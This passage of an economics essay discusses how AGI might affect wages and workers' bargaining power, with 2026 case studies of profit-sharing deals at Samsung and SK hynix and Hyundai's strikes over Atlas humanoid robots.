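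Benzell and Fradkin also doubt that we can learn much about the next hundred years from a result about the infinite future. Benzell thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that labour's share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, from about 60 per cent now to perhaps 5, 10 or 20 per cent. He puts the chance of a share below 1 per cent at less than 10 per cent.

### What keeps wages up

Restrepo argues that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they would earn more there than outside it, a competitive economy would already have arranged production that way. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose badly while others gained.

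It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the AGI-free zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them. Benzell and Fradkin imagine people who plan to live off the forest and find that the AI has already taken the wood. Restrepo accepts that wages could then fall, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and the income from such resources would still rise combined. Workers who own no land could still be worse off.

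In *Discussion*, their formal comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from a great deal of it, so moving from partial to full automation could make them worse off. *Discussion* cites research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

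They also warn that the owners of AI could become politically powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work adds. This is a serious weakness in the optimistic result. Employers in the model pay a worker the full value of the compute the worker saves only because they compete for workers. A single owner of all compute could offer barely more than the workers' fallback, and would lose very little if the workers refused.

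Wages for supplementary work can't keep rising with output, because firms would switch to compute once workers earned more than the compute that could replace them would cost. Thompson and colleagues point out that some work is valuable because a person does it. For example, people who watch sport for the human struggle would not watch a machine play. In slides for the chapter, Restrepo answers that even an art form that everyone considered infinitely valuable would support growing wages for only a few stars.

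Thompson and colleagues also show that AGI in Restrepo's strict sense may not be necessary, because machines would only need to do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. People might keep many jobs that machines could never do, yet be unable to hold back growth by refusing to do them.

Rules about who may do a job can also protect human work. Benzell's example is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin can imagine a virtual priest, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted. Similarly, judges might keep their bargaining power if the law required a human judge, even though Restrepo classes their work as supplementary.

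Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to remain a bottleneck, and they reply directly to Restrepo that people "will indeed be missed". But his first premise is that machines can do all valuable work, including checking. Their objection is therefore about whether such AI will exist, and it doesn't challenge his reasoning about an economy that has it.

### Why comparative advantage does not restore leverage

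A common reply to fears about AI is that comparative advantage will always leave people something to do. An article on the economics website Econlib, for example, compares people to an apprentice who winds bobbins for a more skilled master. Restrepo agrees that human work would keep some value for this reason, but he doesn't think people and AI would each specialise in different work. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, wine would become scarce, as houses did in the earlier example, and AI would start to make it too.

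Standard trade theory allows for this. Deardorff's *The Ricardian Model* (2007) covers the case where one country is too small to satisfy world demand for the good in which it specialises. The larger country then makes both goods, and the two countries trade at the relative price the larger one would have had without trade, so the larger country neither gains nor loses from trading.

In the earlier example, Northland gave up 2 tonnes of grain for each machine it built, Southland gave up 6, and they traded one machine for 4 tonnes. Suppose AGI makes Northland's economy so large that Southland can't grow enough grain for it. Northland then has to grow grain as well, and competition among its producers pushes the price of a machine down to 2 tonnes.

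At this price, Southland gains more from trade than before. It spends 20 hours growing grain and receives a machine that would have taken it 60 hours to build. Northland gains nothing, because it could have grown the 2 tonnes itself in the 10 hours it spent on the machine. If trade stopped, only Southland would be worse off, so it has no leverage to defend this price.

Northland could also demand terms that are worse for Southland. In *An Inframarginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model*, Cheng, Sachs and Yang find that a country producing both goods would impose a tariff, while a country producing only one would prefer free trade. Southland would still benefit from buying a machine at any price below 6 tonnes, so a government that controlled all of Northland's trade could take almost all the gain. Workers selling their labour to the owners of compute are in much the same position as Southland.

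Restrepo's model has no countries, so applying it to international trade is an extension. The extension best fits countries that mainly export human work, such as software or office services. These countries could not charge more for that work than the cost of the compute that would replace it, and a customer with plenty of compute would lose little by buying elsewhere.

Restrepo's argument applies less well to countries that export minerals, specialised machines or factory goods, which extra compute cannot quickly replace. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that no country can make advanced chips alone, and describes a hypothetical in which a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a country that led in AI and already produced more than half of the world's output might accept that loss if its economy would then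 double every year. It could also replace its suppliers gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

If several American companies competed to sell AI to German manufacturers, the Germans might keep most of the benefit, but a single company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of it. Governments have options that few individual workers do, such as building their own data centres or copying the leader's technology.

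### A smooth or an abrupt change

How much time workers have for bargaining depends on what limits automation. Restrepo describes two extreme cases. In the smooth one, software can already do the work but compute is scarce. Suppose an insurance assessor earns $40 an hour and the compute needed to do an hour of her work costs $60. Her firm keeps her. When growing supply lowers the cost of compute to $40, firms start to use it, and her pay then falls with that cost to $38, $35 and so on.

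She can see this coming by watching the price of compute, and she has time to look for other work or negotiate. But her bargaining power is limited from the start, because the firm would rather automate than pay her more than $60. Total wages across the economy rise throughout such a transition. Restrepo also finds that research should have priority for scarce compute at first, which would delay automation elsewhere.

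In the abrupt case, compute is plentiful but nobody yet has software that can do the job. The assessor might earn $100 an hour because her work is essential and no machine can do it. When the software arrives, firms adopt it immediately. If she has no other work that machines can't do, her pay drops to the cost of the compute needed to do her job, which might be $20 an hour. She would do well to sign a long contract before her employer expects the software, because her leverage is greatest just before it arrives.

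In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) thinks the present looks more like the abrupt case. He points to American construction workers on data-centre projects, who earn about $81,800 a year, 32 per cent more than those on other sites, according to the hiring platform Skillit. But any building boom could produce such a premium, so it is weak evidence about AI. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with limited compute holding back the automation of some tasks and missing software holding back others.

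### If some physical work always needs people

Bara challenges the premise that machines will eventually be able to do everything. He starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people do easily, such as handling objects, are much harder for computers than mathematics or logic. He shows that if machines could never do some essential physical task, labour would keep a constant share of income for ever.

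His result corresponds to the earlier formula in which output is √(Q × L). If compute grows from 20 to 2,000 while labour stays at 20, output rises from 20 to 200. Labour still receives half, so its income rises from 10 to 100, and a general strike would still stop all production. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI (2026)* similarly predicts that, if AI can do only some essential tasks, all workers will move to the remaining ones and earn high pay.

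The constant share results from the formula Bara chose. Workers would eventually receive all income with the lower elasticity of substitution that Jones and Tonetti prefer, while an elasticity above one would drive their share to zero even though machines could never do the physical task. Restrepo lets automation costs differ widely between tasks and requires only that they be finite, although Bara describes Restrepo as assuming that every task costs the same to automate. The two therefore differ on whether some essential task is impossible to automate or merely very expensive.

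In his numerical example, Bara assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and that compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labour's share falls to a half. After about 92 years they can do the physical work too, and the share falls to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, machines could do the physical work after only 27 years. Workers whose tasks take more compute to automate have more time before machines can do them, but how much more depends on how fast compute grows.

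### Will compute keep growing?

Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will grow as steadily as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent between 1994 and 2003 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can partly compensate for slower hardware progress. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold gain.

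If both kinds of progress slowed, spending would have to rise in proportion to compute, and many tasks might never be worth automating. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In the example Y = Q + 10, if compute stopped growing at 90, labour would keep 10 per cent of income indefinitely. Scarce minerals could also limit growth, however capable AI became.

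Building new compute also requires investment, and some of that money comes from wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when the income from machines becomes large enough to pay for further automation by itself. Until then, automation that cut wages too quickly could undermine its own funding. Workers would struggle to use this as leverage, because millions of savers would have to withhold their money together. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors who plan ahead may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

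People who help produce compute are in a stronger position. While chips and electricity are scarce, a strike by the workers who supply them reduces Q, so the owners of compute can lose far more than the strikers' wages.

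## Memory-chip workers at Samsung and SK hynix

Workers at two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make memory chips that AI needs. In 2026 they obtained about a tenth of their employers' chip profits, which means a bonus of around half a million dollars for many of them.

### Why memory limits the supply of AI

AI chips do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers they need. A language model produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. Suppose that part takes up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can read it 50 times a second, so in this simple case the model can't produce more than 50 words a second, however fast the processor is.

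High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster than conventional memory. Manufacturers stack memory chips, put the stack next to the processor and link the two with thousands of short connections. Almost all HBM comes from SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron.

A new memory factory usually takes two or three years to build and equip. Until then, companies can increase HBM output mainly by converting existing production lines from ordinary memory. HBM takes roughly three times as much factory capacity for the same amount of storage. Each converted line leaves less memory for phones and computers, so demand from AI makes all memory scarce.

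Profits give an idea of how scarce memory became. SK hynix was heading for an operating profit of 250 trillion won ($179 billion) in 2026, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). That is about $5 million for each of its 35,000 employees. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including wages, but before interest and tax.

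### The strike threat at Samsung

Late in 2025, Samsung's unions began pressing for a fixed share of this profit. They initially wanted 20 per cent, as Lim (2026) reports in *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*. Three unions held a strike vote in March 2026, and 93.1 per cent of voters supported a strike.

On 23 April Choi Seung-ho, who leads the largest union at Samsung, said that an 18-day strike would cost the company 18 trillion won (about $13 billion) in operating profit. His union, the Samsung branch of the Super-Enterprise Union, planned to start the strike on 21 May. The two sides reached a settlement on 20 May.

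Choi told a parliamentary hearing in October that the union had not bargained on the premise of a strike, and that the agreement had followed five or six months of talks (권 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*). But the union had named a strike date and a price, and Samsung signed a day before the strike was due to start.

Under the agreement, Samsung will put 10.5 per cent of its chip division's operating profit into a special bonus, on top of its existing incentive scheme. Individual payouts have no upper limit. The whole division shares 40 per cent of the pool, and the rest goes to business units based on their performance, as Jie (2026) explains in *Samsung Electronics to pay chip division special bonus in spring 2027*. Samsung will pay the bonus in treasury shares, which are shares it has bought back. The scheme runs from 2026 to 2035, subject to conditions, according to 박 (2026)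 in *삼성전자, 전삼노 성과급 재협상 요구 거부…"기존 합의 유효*.

Choi told parliament that 80 per cent of voting members had approved the deal. Some will receive more than $400,000, according to *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Samsung plans to pay the bonus in late March or early April 2027, after its shareholders vote on it.

### What a stoppage would have cost

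Choi's estimate comes to 1 trillion won a day. Samsung agreed to give up 10.5 per cent of its profit each year for a decade, or about 38 days' profit a year (0.105 × 365). It did so to avoid a strike that, by the union's own estimate, would have cost it 18 days' profit once. On these figures alone, Samsung would have lost less by letting the workers strike.

Samsung had other reasons to settle, however. If the union had gone on strike, the company would still have had to offer something to end the dispute, and the union could have struck again. A stoppage can also ruin chips that have already spent weeks in production, and customers might have given their next long-term contracts to SK hynix or Micron. SK hynix had already promised its staff 10 per cent, so Samsung would have found it harder to keep its engineers if it offered much less.

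Choi's figure may also be too high. Chip factories are highly automated, some staff would probably have kept working, and a union leader addressing a rally has a strong incentive to give a large number.

The workers still got much less than half the profit, which is roughly the share an equal split would give them in the simple bargaining model if Samsung could earn nothing without them. Samsung's fallback was much better than that, because the workers were threatening to stop work for 18 days and it could expect them back afterwards.

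### SK hynix revises a ten-year promise

SK hynix agreed in 2025 to put 10 per cent of operating profit into bonuses for ten years, without a cap. A year later, with the pool on track to reach 25 trillion won, management proposed paying up to 70 per cent of the bonuses in shares instead of cash. The unions threatened collective action.

Negotiators then agreed on 60 per cent in shares, but members of the two production workers' unions rejected this. In September they accepted an even split between shares and cash, with 57.08 per cent in favour. The bonus is worth about 700 million won ($512,000) for each of roughly 33,000 employees (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). By rejecting the earlier offer, the production workers moved about 70 million won each from shares to cash. Office staff and technicians, whose union had accepted that offer, are expected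 to benefit too.

| | Samsung's chip division | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operating profit | 10.5% | 10% |
| Upper limit on bonuses | None | None |
| Form of payment | Shares | Half cash, half shares |
| Stated end of scheme | 2035 | 2034 |
| Size of bonus | Over $400,000 for some | About $512,000 each |
| Vote in favour | 80%, according to Choi | 57.08% |

The form of payment matters because memory companies' share prices move so much. SK hynix shares fell from 2.919 million won at the close on 22 June to 1.5 million on 19 August, as investors worried that the AI building boom was near its peak. An employee's shares worth 350 million won at the June price would have been worth about 180 million won at the August price.

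The revision also shows how much a ten-year promise depends on workers keeping their leverage. Management reopened the deal after one year, and the workers kept most of what it had promised because a strike would still have been very expensive. They might do worse if management tried again when memory chips were plentiful. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor distrust promises of money because they may later lose the leverage that secured them.

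### Why these workers could win

Scarcity is the main explanation, as a comparison with Samsung's other employees suggests. The staff who make its phones, televisions and appliances work under the same labour law as its chip workers, but they each received 6 million won (about $4,300) in shares, roughly a hundredth of the largest chip bonuses. Customers can buy a phone or a washing machine from many other companies. The memory shortage also makes phones more expensive to produce, which reduces the profits that phone staff could ask to share.

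Some staff in the chip division work in businesses other than memory, but they still get part of the 40 per cent that the whole division shares. An individual's bonus therefore depends partly on how the company and the unions grouped staff for the bonus, as well as on whether that person could stop production of anything scarce.

The threat was stronger because chip production is concentrated in a few companies. Customers had only two other major suppliers, and neither could expand production quickly. This concentration also gives governments leverage over chip supply, but it helps workers in another way, since a few tens of thousands of workers at one company can organise more easily than workers spread across hundreds of companies.

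South Korean law also helped the workers. Employers generally can't hire outsiders to do the work of people on a lawful strike, and they find it hard to dismiss permanent staff. Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, told Bloomberg that this made the bonus agreements almost "a free option" for workers, who share the profits in good years and are protected in bad ones.

Samsung's experience in 2023 supports him. The chip division lost about 15 trillion won that year and paid no bonus, but wages still rose by 4 per cent. Under SK hynix's new agreement, staff share a little of the risk, because the company can defer up to 3 per cent of wages when it makes a loss. Deferring 3 per cent of an ordinary salary is a small sacrifice compared with a bonus of 700 million won.

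Finally, the unions bargained during a boom. They won a percentage of profit, so workers' payouts will rise automatically if the shortage gets worse and fall when it ends. New factories could open long before the agreements expire, and if memory prices then fell far enough to wipe out the profits, the workers' 10 per cent share would pay nothing. A permanent pay rise would have protected them better, but it would have been worth much less in 2026.

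### Anger among Samsung's other workers

About 7,000 people, mostly from the phone and appliance division, protested outside Samsung's Suwon site on 16 July. An employee of 37 years told the crowd that the negotiations made him feel as if the company had rejected his whole career, as 황 (2026) reports in *"37년 헌신이 부정당했다"⋯삼성전자 수원사업장 뒤덮은 7000명의 검은 물결*. At the October hearing, the opposition politician Woo Jae-joon suggested that the division's profits had helped pay for the chip business's investment and staff during its losses in 2023. His fairness argument is reasonable, but the division had little bargaining power to back it up.

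The settlement divided the Super-Enterprise Union. It had been the first union to represent a majority of Samsung's workforce, but it lost that status in early June, as Fan (2026) reports in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*. About 18,000 members had left, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026).

A rival union, Donghaeng, now has about 30,900 members, or about 63 per cent of the phone and appliance division. It wants a bonus fund based on the whole company's results (박, 2026, *삼성전자 동행노조 새 위원장 선출…손용호 후보 당선*). The Super-Enterprise Union has refused to bargain jointly with it in 2027. In November, organisers filed papers to set up a sixth and a seventh union at Samsung within nine days of each other (류, 2026, *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*).

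This split may not weaken the chip workers much, since they can stop memory production without help from television workers. But it is a serious problem for the phone and appliance staff, because joint bargaining is their best chance of using the chip workers' leverage, and the chip workers have little financial reason to share it.

Subcontractors did even worse. When Choi was asked at the hearing how bonuses should reflect the contribution of suppliers and subcontracted firms, he said the union would consider it during the 2027 talks. Some subcontracted workers may have leverage, because a chip factory also depends on the people who maintain its equipment and supply its chemicals. But they work for separate companies, which makes it harder for them to act together.

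### Demands spread to other companies

Workers elsewhere soon asked for similar deals. In June, thousands of employees of Kakao, which runs South Korea's largest messaging service, went on strike for the first time and demanded up to 15 per cent of operating profit. Unions at the telecoms company LG Uplus and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries wanted at least 30 per cent. Hyundai's car workers, who also went on strike over bonuses, demanded protection against robots as well.

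Few of these workers control anything as scarce as memory. Kakao was restructuring, and a short strike there would probably matter much less to its users than a missing shipment of HBM would to an AI company. In *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, Nam (2026) doubts that the chipmakers' bonuses will become normal elsewhere. The Samsung deal may have changed what other workers thought was fair without giving them more bargaining power to get it.

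### The government narrows the right to strike

A revised South Korean trade union law, the Yellow Envelope Act, had made it easier to strike when it took effect in March 2026. It allowed workers to lawfully dispute some management decisions that change working conditions, and it gave subcontracted workers wider bargaining rights. Critics feared that its unclear boundaries would encourage disputes (Park, 2026, *South Korea rethinks Yellow Envelope Act as labour union demands mount*).

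On 3 September the labour ministry issued guidance under which employers need not bargain over demands for a fixed percentage of profit and unions may not strike over them. Vice-minister Kwon Chang-jun argued that shareholders and creditors also have legal rights to that money. Five days later, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, a former labour activist, said that Samsung's planned strike would have been illegal if the guidance had existed in the spring.

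Companies can still agree to share profits voluntarily. Unions can still strike for a fixed sum or a percentage of salary if the payment counts as a working condition, according to 박 (2026), in *'N% 성과급'에 선 그은 정부…노동계·경제계 모두 반발*. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions called this distinction arbitrary.

However, it could make a large difference to what workers receive. Suppose a company's profit rises from 50 trillion won to 250 trillion. A 10 per cent share grows from 5 trillion to 25 trillion, while a fixed payment of 5 trillion stays the same until the union can negotiate again. Under the guidance, workers can still bargain over each year's bonus, but it is harder for them to secure a share of future growth.

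The ministry also ruled out strikes against the decision to introduce AI or robots, though unions may still strike over resulting changes such as transfers to other jobs. Business groups want the government to rule out strikes over those transfers as well.

Lim (2026) notes in *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves* that the guidance applied immediately but does not bind the courts. A judge could still find a strike over profit sharing lawful. But a union must now weigh the risk that its members would lose their legal protection. That makes the threat to strike less credible, so the government reduced the workers' leverage even though it did nothing about the memory shortage.

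### Attempts to overturn the Samsung deal

No challenge to the agreement had succeeded by early December 2026. In June a court in Suwon refused Donghaeng's request to suspend it. The judges doubted that Donghaeng still had the rights of a participating union when members voted on the deal, because it had withdrawn from the joint bargaining team. In August Donghaeng complained to a regional labour commission that the negotiators had failed to represent its members fairly. If the commission agrees, it could order corrections to the pay agreement, according to 강 (2026), *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*.

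A second union, the National Samsung Electronics Union, voted in December to reject the bonus clause and seek an injunction against payment. It hopes to do better than Donghaeng because it stayed in the bargaining team, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효*. It argues that it authorised the Super-Enterprise Union to negotiate pay for 2026, not a ten-year scheme. But its negotiators signed the agreement in May, which seems a serious weakness in its case. On 7 December Samsung refused to renegotiate.

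A group representing individual investors filed criminal complaints against the chief executives of both companies in July over their bonus deals (Lee, 2026, *Shareholder group files criminal complaints over Samsung, SK hynix bonus deals*). Its leader, Min Kyung-kwon, said in October that he also planned to ask a court to declare that the Samsung deal had never been a valid collective agreement, and he was considering filing the case in November (NewsTomato, 2026, *삼성전자 성과급 합의 무효 넘어 '부존재' 다툰다…주주단체 소송 추진*). The shareholder vote in March 2027 may matter more, because Samsung has made the payment depend on it. At the October hearing, Choi would not say whether his union would accept a defeat in that vote.

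### Do AI's suppliers have to share its gains?

An optimistic reading of these disputes is that the AI industry has to share its gains. AI developers need data centres, data centres need memory, and memory companies need their workers, so some of the money spent on AI reaches people who own no part of the industry. Both companies conceded large sums without a strike.

Few workers shared in the gains, however. SK hynix pays its bonuses to about 35,000 people in a country where almost 29 million have jobs, and even within Samsung, the gains went largely to the chip division. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that AI's suppliers have to share their gains with workers who can stop the supply, and only while it is scarce.

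Those who missed out also responded. Phone workers left the union, shareholders went to court, and the government restricted strikes over profit sharing less than four months after the settlement. The chip workers could lose some of their leverage through politics before anyone builds enough factories to end the shortage.

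## Hyundai's car workers and the Atlas humanoid robot

Like Samsung's chip workers, workers at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, bargained over money, but they also wanted a say in whether robots could take over their jobs. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the Atlas humanoid robot. In the summer of 2026, Hyundai's Korean workers stopped work for 60 hours. They won higher pay but not the right to refuse the robots.

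### What humanoid robots could do in late 2026

Most robots in car factories are fixed arms that weld, paint or lift. Hansen (2026) reports in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything* that cars at Hyundai's newest American plant, near Savannah, Georgia, go through many production steps with no person in sight, but people still do crucial work there. Hyundai wants humanoids to do some of that work because a robot shaped like a person can use the same aisles, shelves and tools as people do.

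Atlas's maker says the robot can lift 50 kilograms, or 30 kilograms continuously, and reach 2.3 metres. It runs for about four hours on a battery and changes the battery itself, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). These figures measure strength and endurance rather than speed or reliability.

Figure, a rival American company, published more useful numbers in November 2025 in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Its robot had spent about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure says the robot handled more than 90,000 parts, took 84 seconds per cycle of three, and placed over 99 per cent correctly. At that pace, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean slightly more than one misplaced part an hour, which could be expensive if each one stopped the line. The forearm, which contains much of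 the machinery for moving the hand, broke most often.

Atlas is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 Hyundai opened a centre at the Georgia site to train and test it, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). In November Atlas had its first real-world test in a semiconductor factory, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). Hyundai plans to give it regular work in Georgia from 2028, starting with sequencing, and hopes to move on to assembly by 2030. Sequencing means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them, which is mostly picking up and placing known objects. Assembly also involves threading flexible cables and pushing clips until they catch, which depend much more on touch.

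Robots learn these skills slowly because few recordings of physical work exist in a form they can use, whereas language models learned from text that people had already written. A video of someone fitting a door seal doesn't record how hard the person pushed, so Atlas's trainers operate the robot by remote control and record what it does. The roboticist Ken Goldberg notes in *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. If 100 trainers each recorded six hours a day for 250 days, they would produce 150,000 hours of robot data, or about 17 years. That is far less than 100,000 years, though an hour of movement and an hour of reading are not really comparable.

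Companies can supplement the recordings with simulations, and robots already at work produce more data. A skill one Atlas learns can also be copied to every other Atlas, whereas each new human worker has to learn it separately. Automation could therefore look slow for years and then spread quickly through many factories.

### What a robot would cost

The Asia Business Daily (2026) reports a financial-industry estimate that an Atlas costs about 200 million won ($130,000). Maintenance could cost up to 14 million won a year, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

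If an Atlas lasted five years, it would cost 270 million won (200 + 5 × 14). A worker paid 100 million won a year, the round figure the union uses, would cost 500 million over the same period. The robot would pay for itself if it did 54 per cent as much work as the person. Hyundai's Korean lines run two shifts a day, and a robot that worked both would break even at 27 per cent of each worker's output. The real thresholds would be higher, because this leaves out installation, electricity and the engineers who keep robots running.

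Hyundai's car workers were still essential in 2026 because Atlas was in training. Once Atlas can do their tasks, wages are unlikely to protect them for long.

### From the union's warning to the strikes

Hyundai Motor Group announced in January 2026 at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas, that it planned to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028, as Axios reports in *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). In May the group told investors that it would put more than 25,000 of the robots into Hyundai and Kia factories.

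Within weeks of the January announcement, the union responded in a letter to members, seen by Reuters (*Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat to*, 2026), that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without an agreement between the union and management. Vice-chairman Jang Jae-hoon had already said that Atlas would do dangerous and repetitive jobs and that robots would create new kinds of work.

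The union then added "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to its demands for the annual wage talks, as Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. It also wanted a bonus worth 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, over 3 trillion won in total. On 24 June, 34,371 of its 39,668 members voted to authorise a strike, or 86.65 per cent of the membership and 92 per cent of those who voted (양, 2026, *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*).

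Partial strikes began on 13 July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) describes them as the first stoppage over humanoid robots in the world's car industry. According to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026), Hyundai disagreed, saying that the dispute was about pay and working conditions and that the first Atlas robots would work only in the United States.

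Both accounts are partly right. The union had formally demanded job security under AI, but *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists the main disagreements as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers. Robots were probably not the issue over which members were most willing to lose wages.

On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then it had called 15 strikes, which added up to 60 hours for each shift and 120 hours of disruption on the production lines.

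*Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts Hyundai's lost sales at more than 1 trillion won, while industry sources cited in Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put them at more than 2.3 trillion won and 55,200 vehicles. The higher estimate works out at about 42 million won a vehicle, which is a plausible average price. The lower one would be only 18 million won a vehicle if it covered the same number, so it probably counts fewer lost vehicles. Both figures measure revenue rather than profit, and Hyundai could recover some of that revenue by building the cars later.

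### What the union asked for and what it got

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, after 111 days of talks.

| The union's demand | The settlement |
|---|---|
| No robots without its agreement, and guaranteed employment as AI arrives | Information about new technology, talks about employment, and 500 new production workers by the end of 2028 |
| 149,600 won more base pay a month | 100,000 won more |
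| A bonus of 30% of net profit | Four months' base pay plus 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | Retirement at 65 if the law changes |
| Higher regular bonuses | Postponed to the 2027 talks |

The cash bonus comes to about 26 million won ($19,000) for a worker on average base pay, a small fraction of what Samsung's memory workers expect. Hyundai's union can stop the supply of Hyundais, but customers can buy from other carmakers.

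The agreement contains much less about robots than the union wanted. Hyundai promised to share progress on new businesses and technologies "transparently". The two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), which is based on a copy of the agreement that Reuters saw. The union also accepted that robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) were essential to Hyundai's future.

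Members approved the deal on 31 August by 19,183 votes to 11,914. Those in favour made up 61.55 per cent of those who voted, but only 48.4 per cent of the whole membership. The union valued the package at 40.84 million won per member. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a hostile far-left account, reports that the company had offered a monthly rise of 80,000 won. The final deal raised base pay by only 20,000 won a month more than that offer.

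### Kia's workers get the same cash without striking

Kia, Hyundai's sister company, settled with its own union later the same day. Its workers had asked for the same rise in base pay, a bonus of 30 per cent of operating profit, a four-and-a-half-day week and retirement at 65. In July, 82 per cent of members had backed a strike, and the union planned to start partial stoppages on 26 August.

Kia's management settled a day before strikes were due to begin. Workers received 100,000 won more in monthly base pay and several bonuses, listed in *파업 하루 앞두고"…기아, 6년 연속 무분규 잠정합의* (송, 2026). The bonuses total 400 per cent of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, the same cash that Hyundai's workers got. Each Kia worker also received 47 shares in the company. On 28 August, 64.1 per cent of voters approved the wage deal and 63.1 per cent approved the wider collective agreement, according to *기아 노사,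 임단협 최종 타결* (홍, 2026).

Kia's workers may have benefited from the strikes at Hyundai. Once Hyundai Motor Group had settled with Hyundai's union, offering Kia's union less would have risked another strike. Kia's workers lost no wages, while each Hyundai worker on strike lost up to 60 hours' pay.

Kia's union did no better on automation. It had asked for a special body to protect workers' rights in the age of AI, but it signed a separate accord in which the two sides promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry and cooperate on job security. The accord also covers accident prevention, but its published terms include no job guarantee or veto.

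### Why stopping today's cars did not give control over tomorrow's robots

Atlas will start work at a factory in Georgia that the Korean union cannot shut down, so a strike at Hyundai's main Korean complex, in Ulsan, would not stop the robots' training. If the robots work well in Georgia, Hyundai can bring a tested system to Korea and will know much more accurately what it would gain by replacing people.

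Expanding in Georgia also improves Hyundai's fallback in any future strike. The union said in January that the plant could build fewer than 100,000 cars a year, and that Hyundai wanted to raise this above 500,000 by 2028. With an extra 400,000 a year, or about 33,000 a month, the plant could in theory replace the 55,200 cars lost in the summer in less than two months, but only for models it was equipped to build and only if it had spare capacity.

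The union sees the expansion as a plan to move Korean production abroad. But Hyundai has another strong reason to expand, because the cars it ships to the United States face a 15 per cent tariff. Its operating profit fell by 30.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of American tariffs. Hyundai cannot move production fast enough to defeat a strike already under way, but each new plant abroad, whatever the reason for building it, makes the next strike in Korea less damaging.

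Timing also helped management, because in August the union was withholding cars that customers wanted immediately, while the robots were not due even in Georgia until 2028. A Hyundai official said in July that the company had made no decision on the matter. Management could therefore promise to talk, restart production and wait. The union would have to threaten a new strike each year to keep up the pressure, and its members would lose wages each time they struck over machines that had not arrived.

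Some members also had little to gain from a veto. A worker aged 57 in 2026 would retire in 2029 under the present rules, a year before Hyundai hopes to use Atlas for assembly even in Georgia. Higher pay and a later retirement age would be worth more to that worker than control over robots, while a 35-year-old, whose vote counts equally, might prefer the reverse.

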